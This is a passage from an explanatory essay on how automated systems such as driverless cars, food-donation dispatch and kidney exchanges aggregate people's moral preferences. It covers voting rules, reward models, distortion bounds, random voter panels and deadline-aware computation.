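*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, by Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton, describes a second problem, which scaling does not remove. Their model has two groups, a majority and a minority. Everyone in a group has the same weights, and both groups' weight vectors have length 1. The alternatives are random, with every direction in feature space equally likely.

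Under these assumptions, the share of pairs on which the groups disagree is the angle between their lists divided by 180 degrees. The average list lies between the two, closer to the majority's. The share of disputed pairs in which the minority gets its way is

(angle from the majority's list to the average) / (angle from the majority's list to the minority's)

The table applies this formula to a minority of 30 percent.

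| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28.3% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than 30 percent of the disputes, and its share shrinks as the two groups' weights move further apart. When the weights are exact opposites, the minority's cancel only part of the majority's, so the average still points in the majority's direction and the majority wins every dispute.

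An ordinary vote could treat the minority even worse. If both groups answered without noise and the car followed the larger one, the minority would lose every dispute at every angle. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* points out that a fixed bloc of 51 percent can decide every case under standard voting. The table is therefore good evidence that averaging is not proportional, but it gives little reason to replace averaging with a full vote.

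A fast decision can also be proportional. Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose the angular mean, the list of weights with the smallest average squared angle to the voters' lists. The car would still store only 23 weights. When two groups split 70 to 30, the angular mean lies exactly 30 percent of the way from the majority's list to the minority's, so the minority wins 30 percent of the disputes. The paper proves that, for any number of groups, each group will agree with the collective ranking on at least its proportional share of pairs over many decisions, provided the alternatives are spread evenly in all directions.

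This proportionality can require the collective list to give weight to a feature that neither group cares about. Suppose the groups have exactly opposite views about passengers and neither cares about dogs. For the minority to get its way in 30 percent of disputes, the collective list has to lie 54 degrees from the majority's. If those are the only two features, its weight for dogs is 0.81 in size and its weight for passengers is 0.59. The number of dogs would then sway which group gets its way, much like a coin toss.

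For the people who used the Moral Machine, the choice of average may not matter much. Baharav and colleagues tested five methods on three datasets, including the Moral Machine's, and found that the voters' weights were similar enough for all five to be proportional. The methods differed greatly only when the researchers selected subsets of the data with more disagreement. On those subsets, the angular mean did much better than the ordinary average, and a voting rule that could adjust to each set of alternatives did better still.

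### Misreporting preferences

Feffer and colleagues also ask what happens if people misreport their preferences to get their way. If a minority of 30 percent has a list at 90 degrees to the majority's, the majority can report a list tilted about 25 degrees away from the minority's. The average then matches the majority's true list, and the majority wins every dispute. Neither side can do better by changing its report alone, so the result is a Nash equilibrium.

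They prove that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium, as long as neither group picks its report at random. If the groups are too strongly opposed (more than about 155 degrees apart in this example), there is no equilibrium, so at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

This probably did not affect the Moral Machine data, because visitors clicked on pictures instead of reporting weights, and one person among 1.3 million had almost no influence on the average. An organised campaign would be a more realistic danger if the answers controlled real cars. Without scaling, its members could gain influence just by following one simple rule in every answer, since perfectly consistent answers produce very large weights.

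If the car used the median of each weight, no individual would gain by lying, but in the two-group model the majority would win every dispute even if everyone were honest. Under random dictatorship, the car follows the weights of one randomly chosen person. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30 percent minority decides 30 percent of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues use random dictatorship as their main example of a method that gives people no reason to lie. However, it ignores everyone except the person chosen, and economists have long objected that it leaves too much to chance.

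### Several group models instead of one

Using a few group models, as Noothigattu and colleagues suggested, would prevent the reversal in the example with three voters. Two models would be enough, one with a strength of 1 and two thirds of the vote, and the other with a strength of −3 and one third. Option *a* would then get 56.1 percent of the vote, exactly as it does in the full vote.

The extra computation at runtime would be trivial. With the Borda count and ten alternatives, a hundred groups would need roughly 140,000 operations, or 0.00014 milliseconds on the chip assumed earlier. Even a hundred thousand groups would take about 0.14 milliseconds.

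More groups bring the result closer to the full vote, but this does not necessarily help minorities, because the full vote may ignore them. A system with group models could instead use a voting rule that shares out decisions among the groups over time. Chandak, Goel and Peters tested this in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*. They trained one model for each country on Moral Machine answers, generated new dilemmas, and had each model approve its top-ranked alternatives. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of answers from every country. When the countries disagreed, proportional voting spread satisfaction much more evenly among them than the single model.

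Of the three voting rules studied, only Sequential Phragmén could work in a car, because it can decide each dilemma as it arises. Proportional Approval Voting needs every dilemma in advance, and the Method of Equal Shares needs the total number of dilemmas. Sequential Phragmén gives less influence to voters who have already approved many of the earlier decisions, so it needs a record of those decisions. One car may never face a second dilemma, so a whole fleet would have to share the record, which the cars could download between emergencies.

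The experiment did not measure how closely group models match a vote among individuals. Countries are also crude groups, because people with opposite views end up in the same national model. Dong and colleagues, who also use countries as voters, could include only 137. They had to leave out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model was right less than half the time on its own training data.

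### Training on pooled comparisons

Chatbot developers use people's choices between pairs of responses to fit a reward model, a program that scores each response. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. When developers fit a single reward model, they ignore who made which choice, so the model represents everyone's preferences together, as the car's summary does.

The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, under which people prefer response y to response z with probability

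P(y beats z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here r is the score, and σ is an S-shaped curve much like Φ. If developers pooled many answers from the three voters, option a would win 56.1 percent of the time. The reward model would score a about 0.25 higher than b, so its scores would favor a, while the average of the weights does not.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that such a model ranks options exactly as the Borda count does. They define an option's Borda score as the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn option. If the model predicted too few wins for some option, raising that option's score would improve the fit. At the best fit, therefore, the predicted and actual rates are equal:

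Borda(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over randomly drawn options z

The right-hand side increases with r(y), and the average is over the same options for every y, so an option with a higher Borda score must have a higher r.

The proof assumes that developers have enough data to know how often people prefer each option to every other. It also assumes that the model can score each option independently of the rest, with no limit on the score, and that the two options in each pair are drawn independently at random from the same pool. Real reward models have limited data and calculate scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues showed that such a model can even contradict a unanimous preference.

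The option the reward model ranks highest also depends on how common each option is in the pool, even when people's preferences stay the same. In the earlier example, five people choose between swerving, the lorry and the wall. If all three options are equally common and identical options count as a tie, the lorry wins 63 percent of its comparisons and swerving wins 57 percent. If the wall makes up only 10 percent of the pool and the other two make up 45 percent each, swerving wins 55.5 percent and the lorry 50.5 percent.

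Some developers replace the answers to each comparison with the majority's choice before they fit the model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this turns the Borda count into the Copeland rule, so a narrow win counts as much as a unanimous one. Other developers train separate reward models for different groups. One method is designed to find a small set of models whose combined choices match the population's, without sorting people into groups first. Car designers could use a similar method to find group models.

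### How much welfare a vote can lose

If strength does measure how much people care, the full vote picks the worse option in the three-voter example. Suppose a is worth 1/3 to each of the first two voters and nothing to the third, while b is worth 1 to the third voter and nothing to the others. The average welfare is 2/9 from a and 1/3 from b. The vote chooses a, although b would give 1.5 times the average welfare.

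The distortion of a voting rule is the largest such factor over all possible populations. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate it for people whose welfare from each option lies between 0 and 1. In their model, a person prefers an option worth u to one worth v with probability σ(η(u − v)). The number η (eta), which is the same for everyone, measures how consistently people choose.

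They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

For the Borda count, they showed that the distortion is at least about η when η is large and grows no faster than η². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, lowered the upper limit to

η · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

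which is exactly twice the minimum for any method.

For η = 5, someone who gets a welfare of 1 from one option and 0 from another chooses the better one 99.3 percent of the time. The fraction in both formulas is 1.0067/0.9933 ≈ 1.014, so no method can guarantee a distortion below 2.53, and the Borda count's distortion never exceeds 5.07. If the best manoeuvre had an average welfare of 0.8, the Borda winner would have at least about 0.16. This is a worst case, and a typical loss could be far smaller.

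The guarantees get worse as people become more consistent. With η = 1, the Borda limit is only 2.16. Noisy choices show how strong people's preferences are, because someone with a slight preference often chooses the option they like less. When people are very consistent, slight and strong preferences produce almost the same answers.

Some of this loss comes from pooling. If designers had many answers from each person and η were the same for everyone, they could recover each person's welfare differences and average them to find the best option with no distortion. The car's summary therefore has an advantage over a vote when everyone is equally consistent and each voter model is accurate, but fourteen answers per person are too few to make the models that accurate.

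Random dictatorship does badly by this measure. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion can come close to the number of alternatives, so with ten manoeuvres it could reach almost 10. So a rule can treat minorities proportionally and still choose manoeuvres that are bad for people on average.

A good average can also hide a poor result for one group. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the best known guarantee for a whole population does not carry over to its subgroups. The paper extends the guarantee to overlapping groups that designers name in advance. Learning a separate solution for each combination of groups would be impractical, because ten groups have up to 1,024 combinations.

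For chatbots, the standard method can do much worse than these limits, because developers also require the trained system to stay close to the original one. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion can then grow exponentially with η, and in some cases without bound. This requirement doesn't apply to a car choosing from a short list of manoeuvres.

### A network trained by two raters

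The Ethical Decision Head, the neural network that Mbrice and colleagues built for collisions that braking cannot prevent, also learned from pooled comparisons and runs without consulting anyone. It takes 40 numbers as input, describing things such as the car's speed and the pedestrians in each possible path, and processes them in two layers of 256 and 128 units. It has about 44,000 weights, so under the earlier assumptions one decision takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

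The researchers used 160 of their 200 scenarios for training and 40 for testing. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on the two raters' answers. Its score made up 70 percent of the reward used to train the network, and a fixed safety score made up the other 30 percent.

The network minimised pedestrian casualties in only 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5 percent). It never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios. A program that always swerved left would probably have done better.

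When the researchers trained the network without human feedback, using only the reward built into the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3 percent. This figure may not be directly comparable with the accuracy with human feedback, because it cannot be a share of the 40 test scenarios (36 correct answers would be 90 percent and 37 would be 92.5 percent). But the improvement is large enough to suggest that the network could learn to minimise casualties and that the human feedback prevented it from doing so.

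Mbrice and colleagues attribute the result to the raters' preference for self-sacrifice and inaction. Neither favours one side of the road, so they do not easily explain why the network swerved right but never left. The researchers also report that the reward model had fitted noise in the raters' answers, so a failure in training could account for some of the result.

Even if the explanation is correct, the study shows little about the public. Both raters came from a college population, and the researchers say their findings describe only these two people. If half the public favoured self-sacrifice and half opposed it, two randomly chosen raters would both favour self-sacrifice a quarter of the time.

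## Consulting individual voter models when decisions are slower

A driverless car with failed brakes may have half a second to hold a vote, while a charity giving away a carload of bread can take minutes. If the designers of slower systems make the same compromises as the car's designers, they must have some reason besides lack of time.

### Food donations in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from donors such as grocery stores with recipients such as shelters and food pantries. Employees called dispatchers choose the recipients, and volunteers deliver the food. On a busy day a dispatcher handles over 100 donations. Dispatchers often made the most convenient choice, so 20 percent of recipients got 70 percent of donations.

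Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe a virtual democracy that they designed with the charity to distribute food more evenly. Its 23 voters were three employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, with a couple who answered together counted as one volunteer. The people who eat the food had no vote, partly because the charity had no contact details for them.

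According to Kahng and colleagues, each voter compared roughly 100 pairs of possible recipients. Seven features described each recipient: travel time from the donor, number of clients, poverty, income and access to healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood, time since the last donation, and number of recent donations. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers, as in the driving system. When a donation arrives, every model ranks the hundreds of possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings.

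Kahng and colleagues put the models' accuracy at about 90 percent for a single comparison. Lee and colleagues tested the models of 14 participants on 50 new comparisons each, and accuracy averaged 83 percent, ranging from 56 to 94 percent.

Even 83 percent is far better than the 60 percent that Wojtowicz and colleagues measured for Moral Machine respondents. One likely reason is that these voters gave about 14 answers per feature, while a typical Moral Machine visitor gave fewer than one. This advantage doesn't depend on slower decisions, because a car's designers could also ask each voter 100 questions beforehand. They would need voters more patient than typical website visitors.

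Participants could also write their own scoring rule and choose between it and the learned model. Ten of the 15 who made this choice preferred the learned model. One man kept his own rule even though it predicted 76 percent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 percent. He thought policy should come from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers.

All but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46 percent of the votes to the charity's employees, 24 percent to recipients, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. This gave each employee about eight times as many votes as each donor.

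### What participants thought of the system

Participants generally said that involving several groups made the algorithm fairer and increased their trust in the charity. One volunteer called the algorithm fair but trusted the charity less after learning that its employees gave little weight to poverty and food access. These opinions are modest evidence because the participants had volunteered for the study, the designers interviewed them, and nobody had yet seen the system allocate real food.

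The system shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked recipients, and the dispatcher picks one. Almost all of the participants were glad that a person would make the final decision. An employee pointed out that the computer would never know that someone at one organisation loved peaches and made peach pies. Lack of time does rule out this safeguard in the car, because nobody can review a list of manoeuvres in half a second.

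Lee and colleagues also ran the system on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of donations and 100 if one recipient gets them all. The index was 68 for the dispatchers' real choices and 42 for the algorithm's. The median delivery distance fell from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The simulation excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but apparently did not account for recipients that would have missed the call or refused the donation. The real improvement might therefore have been smaller.

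In 2019, field deployment was still the researchers' next step. The tool that dispatchers later received seems to be simpler. Food Rescue Hero, the software platform that the charity uses, added a feature called Suggested Nonprofits after research with Min Kyung Lee, who had led the earlier study. According to Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* (July 2024), the feature removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then ranks the rest higher if they are nearby or have not had a donation for a while. The description mentions no voter models. Food Rescue Hero later reported that more food was reaching organisations that had previously received little, but it gave no figures.

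### Why the designers kept every voter model

Kahng and colleagues kept the individual models because, unlike the car's designers, they had few voters and no urgent decisions to make. Lee and colleagues likewise recommend their system only for decisions that can wait about a second or longer. Their system took an average of five seconds to produce a recommendation.

The vote itself can account for very little of those five seconds. For 23 voters, 380 recipients and seven features, the computer does about 61,000 multiplications and then sorts 23 lists, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds. The rest of the delay probably came from the surrounding software, such as the database.

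Keeping the models separate also let the designers show dispatchers how each group ranked a recipient. An average of all the models would have hidden the disagreement between volunteers and employees. One employee said she might use the groups' rankings to decide between two similar recipients.

But with separate models, the designers have to choose a voting rule. That choice hardly matters with the car's summary model, but different rules can give different results when applied to 23 rankings. Mistakes in the predicted rankings also affect some rules more than others.

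### How prediction errors affect a vote

Kahng and colleagues looked for a rule that would usually give the same result from predicted rankings as from true ones. They describe the errors with the Mallows model, in which a voter with the true ranking σ* receives the predicted ranking σ with probability

Pr(σ) = φᵈ / Z

d is the number of pairs whose order differs between the two rankings, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1, and each additional pair in the wrong order multiplies the probability by φ. The prediction is nearly always right when φ is close to 0, and all rankings are equally likely when φ is 1.

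A model is more accurate when it compares a voter's first choice with an alternative far down the voter's ranking than with the runner-up. The measured accuracy, β, therefore determines φ only if we know how far apart the tested alternatives were in the ranking. Kahng and colleagues assume that β is the accuracy for comparing a voter's first choice with the alternative in place κ.

Their main theorem says that the Borda count rarely swaps two alternatives whose true scores are far apart. Let B*(x) be the score of x under the n voters' true rankings and B(x) its score under the predicted ones. For any β above ½ and any ε above 0, there is a constant T such that

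if B*(x)/n ≥ B*(y)/n + 2s and s ≥ T·κ·log κ, then Pr[B(x) > B(y)] ≥ 1 − εⁿ

If ε is less than 1, the chance of a swap shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows.

The gap the theorem requires can be large. Suppose the 23 food-donation models have equal votes and are 90 percent accurate for κ = 30, which makes φ about 0.90. The formula in the proof then guarantees less than a 1 percent chance of a swap once the average scores are 160 points apart, out of a maximum of 379 with 380 recipients. A much smaller gap is probably enough, since swaps quickly became rare as the gap grew in simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. But both the theorem and the simulations assume that the models err independently, which may be false if they all lack the same important feature.

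Kahng and colleagues also proved that rules based on pairwise majorities, such as the Kemeny and Copeland rules, can fail even when the true majorities are large. For example, suppose 55 percent of voters rank a shelter first, a pantry second and a school last, while 45 percent rank the pantry first, the school second and the shelter last. Let φ be ½, so a model swaps two neighbouring alternatives a third of the time.

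| | True rankings | Predicted rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer shelter to pantry | 55% | 47.4% |
| Prefer shelter to school | 55% | 56.9% |
| Prefer pantry to school | 100% | 66.7% |
| Borda points per voter, shelter | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Borda points per voter, pantry | 1.45 | 1.19 |
| Borda points per voter, school | 0.45 | 0.76 |

Under the true rankings, the shelter beats both others, so the Kemeny and Copeland rules select it. Under the predicted rankings, the pantry beats both others and wins. The shelter's supporters rank the pantry right behind it, and their models swap the two a third of the time. The pantry's supporters rank the shelter last, and their models make the opposite mistake only 24 percent of the time. The mistakes reverse the majority because they are more likely for the shelter's supporters. Adding voters does not help, because the share predicted to prefer the shelter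 to the pantry just gets closer to 47.4 percent.

The Borda count selects the pantry both times. Someone who believes in majority rule could object that this is the wrong choice both times, since 55 percent of voters prefer the shelter to the pantry. The theorem is a reason to expect the Borda count to survive prediction errors, but it does not show whether its choice is fair.

### Kidney exchange

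Kidney exchanges are also slow enough for a full vote, but researchers studying how to include people's moral preferences in them used a summary of those preferences instead. In an exchange, patients with willing but medically incompatible donors trade donors. *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tested a way to decide which patients should have priority when several sets of trades would save equally many.

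The researchers recruited 289 people online and described eight types of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily before diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. Each person compared all 28 pairs of types, so the researchers did not have to predict any missing answers. They used the Bradley–Terry model to calculate a score for each type from the 8,092 choices. Under the model, the probability that someone chooses one type over another is the first type's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the 70-year-old heavy drinker with cancer scored 0.003.

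The computer first finds the largest number of transplants it can arrange. Among the sets of trades that achieve this number, it then picks the one with the highest total score. A patient can therefore lose a transplant because of the scores only if someone else gets one instead. In five-year simulations, the exchange matched about 62 percent of patients with or without the scores. With the scores, it matched patients of the highest-scoring type nearly twice as often as those of the lowest-scoring type. The scores had the largest effect on patients whose blood types made them hard to match.

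In kidney exchange, the designers needed a summary of voters' preferences because there are so many alternatives. Each alternative is a set of trades, and a large exchange has far too many sets for voter models to rank one by one. Finding the best set is NP-hard when a cycle of trades can include more than two pairs. If each patient has a fixed score, standard optimisation software can search for the best total without listing every set. Freedman and colleagues give speed as a reason to leave some moral decisions to computers, such as those in driverless cars, but they give a different reason for kidney exchange, which is that the decision depends on a calculation people cannot do themselves.

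This summary also hides disagreement. According to the scores, about 60 percent of people would choose a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer over a 70-year-old with cancer who rarely drank. But the computer will always choose the 30-year-old if two sets of trades differ only in which of these patients they include. When the researchers replaced the scores with nearly equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, the simulated matches barely changed.

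Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their scores for real patients. They say a real exchange would need medical advice and the involvement of patients, donors and doctors.

### A random panel of voter models

A system with too little time to consult everyone could consult a random panel of voter models instead of an average. Suppose it consults k randomly chosen models about one pair of alternatives. Let p be the share of the whole population's models that prefer the first alternative, and p̂ the share in the panel. Hoeffding's inequality, which Kahng and colleagues use in one of their proofs, limits the chance of a large error:

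Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2kt²)

To be within 2 percentage points with 99 percent confidence, the designers set t to 0.02 and the right-hand side to 0.01. This gives k = ln(200)/(2 × 0.02²), or about 6,600 voters. Population size does not appear in the formula, so a panel of this size would be enough for a city or for the whole world.

The next table uses the earlier assumptions about computing speed. It shows how long linear models take to evaluate ten alternatives, and how long a small language model takes to answer one short question as each simulated person.

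| Largest error, with 99% confidence | Panel size | Linear models | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,060 | 0.001 ms | 1.1 s |
| 2 points | 6,623 | 0.01 ms | 6.6 s |
| 1 point | 26,492 | 0.04 ms | 26 s |
| 0.1 points | 2.6 million | 4 ms | 44 min |

A panel saves only about 2 milliseconds for 1.3 million linear models, but for eight billion it reduces the calculation from 11 seconds and 736 gigabytes to 0.01 milliseconds and 0.6 megabytes. The confidence level applies to one pair of alternatives at a time, and about 11,400 voters would be enough to keep all 45 pairs of ten alternatives within 2 points at once. Unlike the summary model, a panel does not let people with large weights count for more than one vote.

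Panels are unreliable when a vote is nearly tied. If 51 percent of the population prefer one alternative, a panel of 6,623 will pick the other about 5 percent of the time. At 50.1 percent, it will do so about 44 percent of the time. Such a mistake overrules only slightly more people than the right choice would have. But if every car drew its own panel, two cars could treat identical emergencies differently. Designers could give all cars the same panel, but if that panel happened to be unrepresentative, it would affect the whole fleet.

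In *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, Micha and Shah studied how well a sample of votes can predict a voting rule's complete ranking. This is usually harder than predicting only the winner, which is all a car needs. When voters' rankings clustered around a common one, 3 percent of the votes were enough to predict most rules' rankings with at least 98 percent accuracy. When all rankings were equally likely, accuracy was below 4 percent for most rules because the alternatives were almost tied. They also constructed close elections in which no rule of the same general kind as the Borda count could predict Borda's ranking, even from all but one of the votes.

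A panel can also miss small minorities. If one person in 10,000 belongs to a group, a panel of 6,623 has a 52 percent chance of including none of them. This rarely changes a majority vote, but it matters if the designers want to protect each group from very bad outcomes. They could draw a fixed number of people from every group and weight their votes by the group's size, but they would have to know in advance which groups need this protection.

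### Language models as individual voters

If a language model simulated each person, the car's chip could consult only about 500 people in half a second. By Hoeffding's inequality, the vote of a panel that size is within about 7 percentage points of the full vote with 99 percent confidence. The language model's mistakes about those people would add to this error.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) examines how such mistakes add up. Its experiments use two language models to imitate voters in three US presidential elections. In the basic version, the model predicts each person's vote several times, and the majority answer counts as that person's vote.

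Taking each person's majority answer over repeated queries can distort the total even when the individual predictions are good. Suppose 100 people each have a 60 percent chance of voting for a candidate, and the language model estimates this correctly. With enough repetitions, the majority answer is "yes" for almost everyone, so the candidate gets nearly 100 percent of the simulated votes instead of about 60. Correcting a mistaken estimate of 70 percent to 60 percent would leave the total just as lopsided, because both figures are above one half.

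*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* addresses this by averaging the probabilities instead of counting majority answers. In the example, this gives 60 percent. Averaging also makes it safe to combine several language models. If each model's estimate of a group's vote is within 4 points of the truth, any weighted average of their estimates is too, which is not guaranteed for majority answers.

Averaging would also save time for a car. Asking 500 simulated people once each estimates the average probability at least as well as asking 50 people ten times each, so the car would need only one answer per person. A larger panel would reduce the sampling error further, but it would not correct the error if the language model wrongly predicts how some group of people would choose.

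## Adjusting the depth of moral evaluation to the time left

The voting systems described so far do a fixed amount of computation, however much time the car has. A system could instead start with a crude answer and improve it for as long as the situation allows. Computer scientists proposed this for robots in the 1980s, and engineers have since tested similar ideas in simulated cars. Those tests covered object recognition and driving, so using these methods for moral evaluation is still a proposal.

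### Anytime algorithms

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the term "anytime algorithm" for a procedure that gives an answer whenever it is stopped and improves that answer the longer it runs. A computer can also suspend the procedure and resume it later with almost no overhead. The paper's example is a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects come out from behind a partition at irregular intervals, so the robot sometimes has plenty of time for one object and sometimes has to deal with several at once.

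Dean and Boddy describe each procedure by a curve that shows how the value of its answer depends on the time spent. An ordinary algorithm gives no usable answer until it finishes, so its curve has a single step. The curve of an anytime algorithm rises gradually, often with diminishing returns. When a robot has to solve several problems with anytime algorithms on one processor, the best strategy is to keep working on whichever answer is improving fastest, among those it still has time to use.

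A car has to make a similar choice between its own components, since it could spend another 50 milliseconds on the vote or on identifying what is in the road. In Tempe, where the software mistook a woman on foot for a bicycle, more time for the vote would have been wasted. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys methods for controlling systems that combine several anytime algorithms.

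### When to stop

More thought can improve an answer, but it also delays the action. Let V(t) be the expected value of the answer after thinking for a time t, and C(t) the cost of having waited that long. The system should stop when the expected gain from another short interval Δ is smaller than the cost of the extra delay:

V(t + Δ) − V(t) < C(t + Δ) − C(t)

This rule works if further evaluation has diminishing returns and each additional moment of delay does at least as much harm as the one before. It fails for an algorithm that produces nothing until it finishes, because the next interval of evaluation would usually seem worthless and the system would stop immediately.

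How much harm a delay does depends on the manoeuvre. In an earlier example, a car travelling at 17.9 m/s with a latency of 0.52 seconds braked for a person 30 metres ahead and hit them at 5.5 m/s. Evaluating the options for another 10 ms before braking would raise the impact speed by about 0.2 m/s. The car should therefore brake first and continue the evaluation while it slows down. If the brakes have failed and the car can only swerve, waiting may do almost no harm until the last moment at which swerving still works, after which further evaluation is useless.

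The system may not know in advance how quickly its answer will improve. *Monitoring the progress of anytime problem-solving* (Hansen and Zilberstein, 1996) presents a method for checking progress while the algorithm runs. The method accounts for the time the checking takes.

### A vote in stages

Suppose a car with failed brakes is two seconds from a collision. Autoware's mean latency and the one second needed to swerve leave about 480 ms for a vote on ten possible manoeuvres. The car could proceed in the following stages, with times calculated under the same assumptions as before.

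| Stage | Added time |
|---|---|
| Use a default prepared in advance | None |
| Apply the summary model | Less than 0.001 ms |
| Consult a random panel of 6,623 linear voter models | 0.01 ms |
| Consult all 1.3 million linear voter models | 2 ms |
| Simulate 400 people with a small language model | 400 ms |

If interrupted at any stage, the car would act on the latest answer it had accepted. With linear models, the stages hardly matter, because even the full vote leaves most of the time unused. The stages would be more useful for a vote of a whole country or for language models.

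Quadrupling the language-model panel's computation only halves its margin of error. After 100 ms, its result for any one pair of manoeuvres would, with 99 percent confidence, be within 16 percentage points of the result from simulating everyone's vote in the same way. After 400 ms, it would be within 8 points.

A later answer may also be worse than an earlier one. If 55 percent of all simulated people preferred one of two manoeuvres, the first 100 people would select the other about 16 percent of the time. The car should therefore keep its earlier answer unless the panel has a clear majority. The required majority should be larger if the car checks the count repeatedly, because each check is another chance to act on a misleading early lead. Even a complete language-model vote might not be better than the linear one, so the designers would have to compare the two offline before deciding which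 overrules the other.

### Deadlines that move with speed and scene

To use such a procedure, the car has to know how much time it has. Yi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Energy-Efficient Adaptive System Reconfiguration for Dynamic Deadlines in Autonomous Driving*, calculate a deadline from the car's speed v:

d(v) = (−v + √(v² + 2λa)) / a

The deadline is the shortest time in which the car could travel a distance λ if its maximum acceleration is a. With λ = 20 metres and a = 2.5 m/s², the deadline is 1.66 seconds at 10 m/s and 0.94 seconds at 20 m/s. Yi and colleagues wanted to save energy by slowing the processor when the deadline was long. They also found that switching to a shorter deadline, as an emergency would require, unavoidably adds some delay, so designers have to leave a safety margin.

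*D3* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that sets a deadline from the car's speed and the predicted paths of others nearby, then divides the time among the car's software components. Each component can use a faster or slower method to fit its share. For object detection, the methods ranged from one that took 20 ms to a more accurate one that took 262 ms.

A slower method can be safer than a faster one. In one calculation, a car travelling at 17 m/s needs 43 metres to stop when it uses a fast detector, but that detector recognises a pedestrian only from 40 metres away. A slower detector recognises the pedestrian from 72 metres, which leaves enough room to stop even with the extra computing time.

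Gog and colleagues tested D3 on a difficult 50-kilometre drive in the CARLA simulator. The car had 78 collisions when its components ran at fixed intervals based on their worst-case running times, 34 with the best fixed deadline, and 25 with moving deadlines. The researchers emphasise the 68 percent reduction from 78 to 25, but the drop from 34 to 25, about 26 percent, better measures the effect of moving the deadline because both versions enforced deadlines.

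In another simulation, a person stepped out from behind a truck. At 12 m/s, the car avoided the collision with a fixed deadline of 200 ms. Longer deadlines made it react too late, and a 125 ms deadline forced it to use a detector that didn't recognise the person until they were 12 metres away. The car also avoided the collision at this speed with the moving deadline, but at 13 m/s it hit the person with every deadline tested.

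Weng and Yun vary the amount of computation within a single neural network. Their simulated car normally processes camera images at three quarters of full resolution. It switches to full resolution within 5 metres of a traffic light, where small details matter, and switches back once it is more than 15 metres away. In one test, this reduced red-light violations from 42 to 15 without causing any collisions. In a test with longer delays, violations fell from 43 to 17. The simulator gave the car the locations of the traffic lights, which a real car could get from a map.

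The network had advance information about where more detail would help, but a car has no such information about moral dilemmas. It would have to recognise a dilemma before evaluating it in more depth. That could be difficult, because a dilemma may depend on details that only the slower method would detect.

### What happens when the car misses a deadline

D3 is designed to cope with late components. When one misses its deadline, a prepared handler immediately supplies a substitute, such as the best path found so far or the previous path adjusted to the car's current position. During a simulated 50-kilometre drive, the car missed 0.6 percent of its overall deadlines without these handlers and none with them. A voting system could handle a late vote the same way, by using the summary model's answer.

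If the failure is more serious, the car needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre. In the Autoware configuration that Yano and Azumi describe, this is an emergency stop based on dead reckoning, which estimates the car's position from its own measured motion. The software for this stop runs on both the main computer and a separate control unit. Yano and Azumi argue that it must have the highest priority, because the car needs it when the normal software is failing. They also want the car to detect, while a computation is still running, that it may miss its deadline, so that the stop can begin early.

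A minimal-risk manoeuvre involves a moral choice. A sudden stop protects people ahead of the car but increases the danger to its passengers and to a motorcyclist following closely. Pulling over might instead endanger a cyclist at the side of the road. If the brakes have failed, the car cannot make an emergency stop, so the default might be to stay on course. In the original example, that would kill the three passengers.

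Designers choose the default action in advance, without knowing who will be in danger. Stopping regardless of anyone's age or sex would satisfy the German ethics commission. The public could still help choose the default by judging how it would work across many likely emergencies. They could vote without a time limit, but the default would also apply in situations where many of the same voters would want an exception.

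### Looking up an answer calculated in advance

Aircraft can avoid most of the calculation during an emergency if it is done in advance. The US Federal Aviation Administration has sponsored ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, as a successor to the one in today's airliners. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions with uncertain results. A computer works backwards from the possible outcomes to find the expected penalty for each instruction to the pilot, such as to climb or descend, in each situation. A near collision carries a very high penalty, and an unnecessary alarm carries a much lower one.

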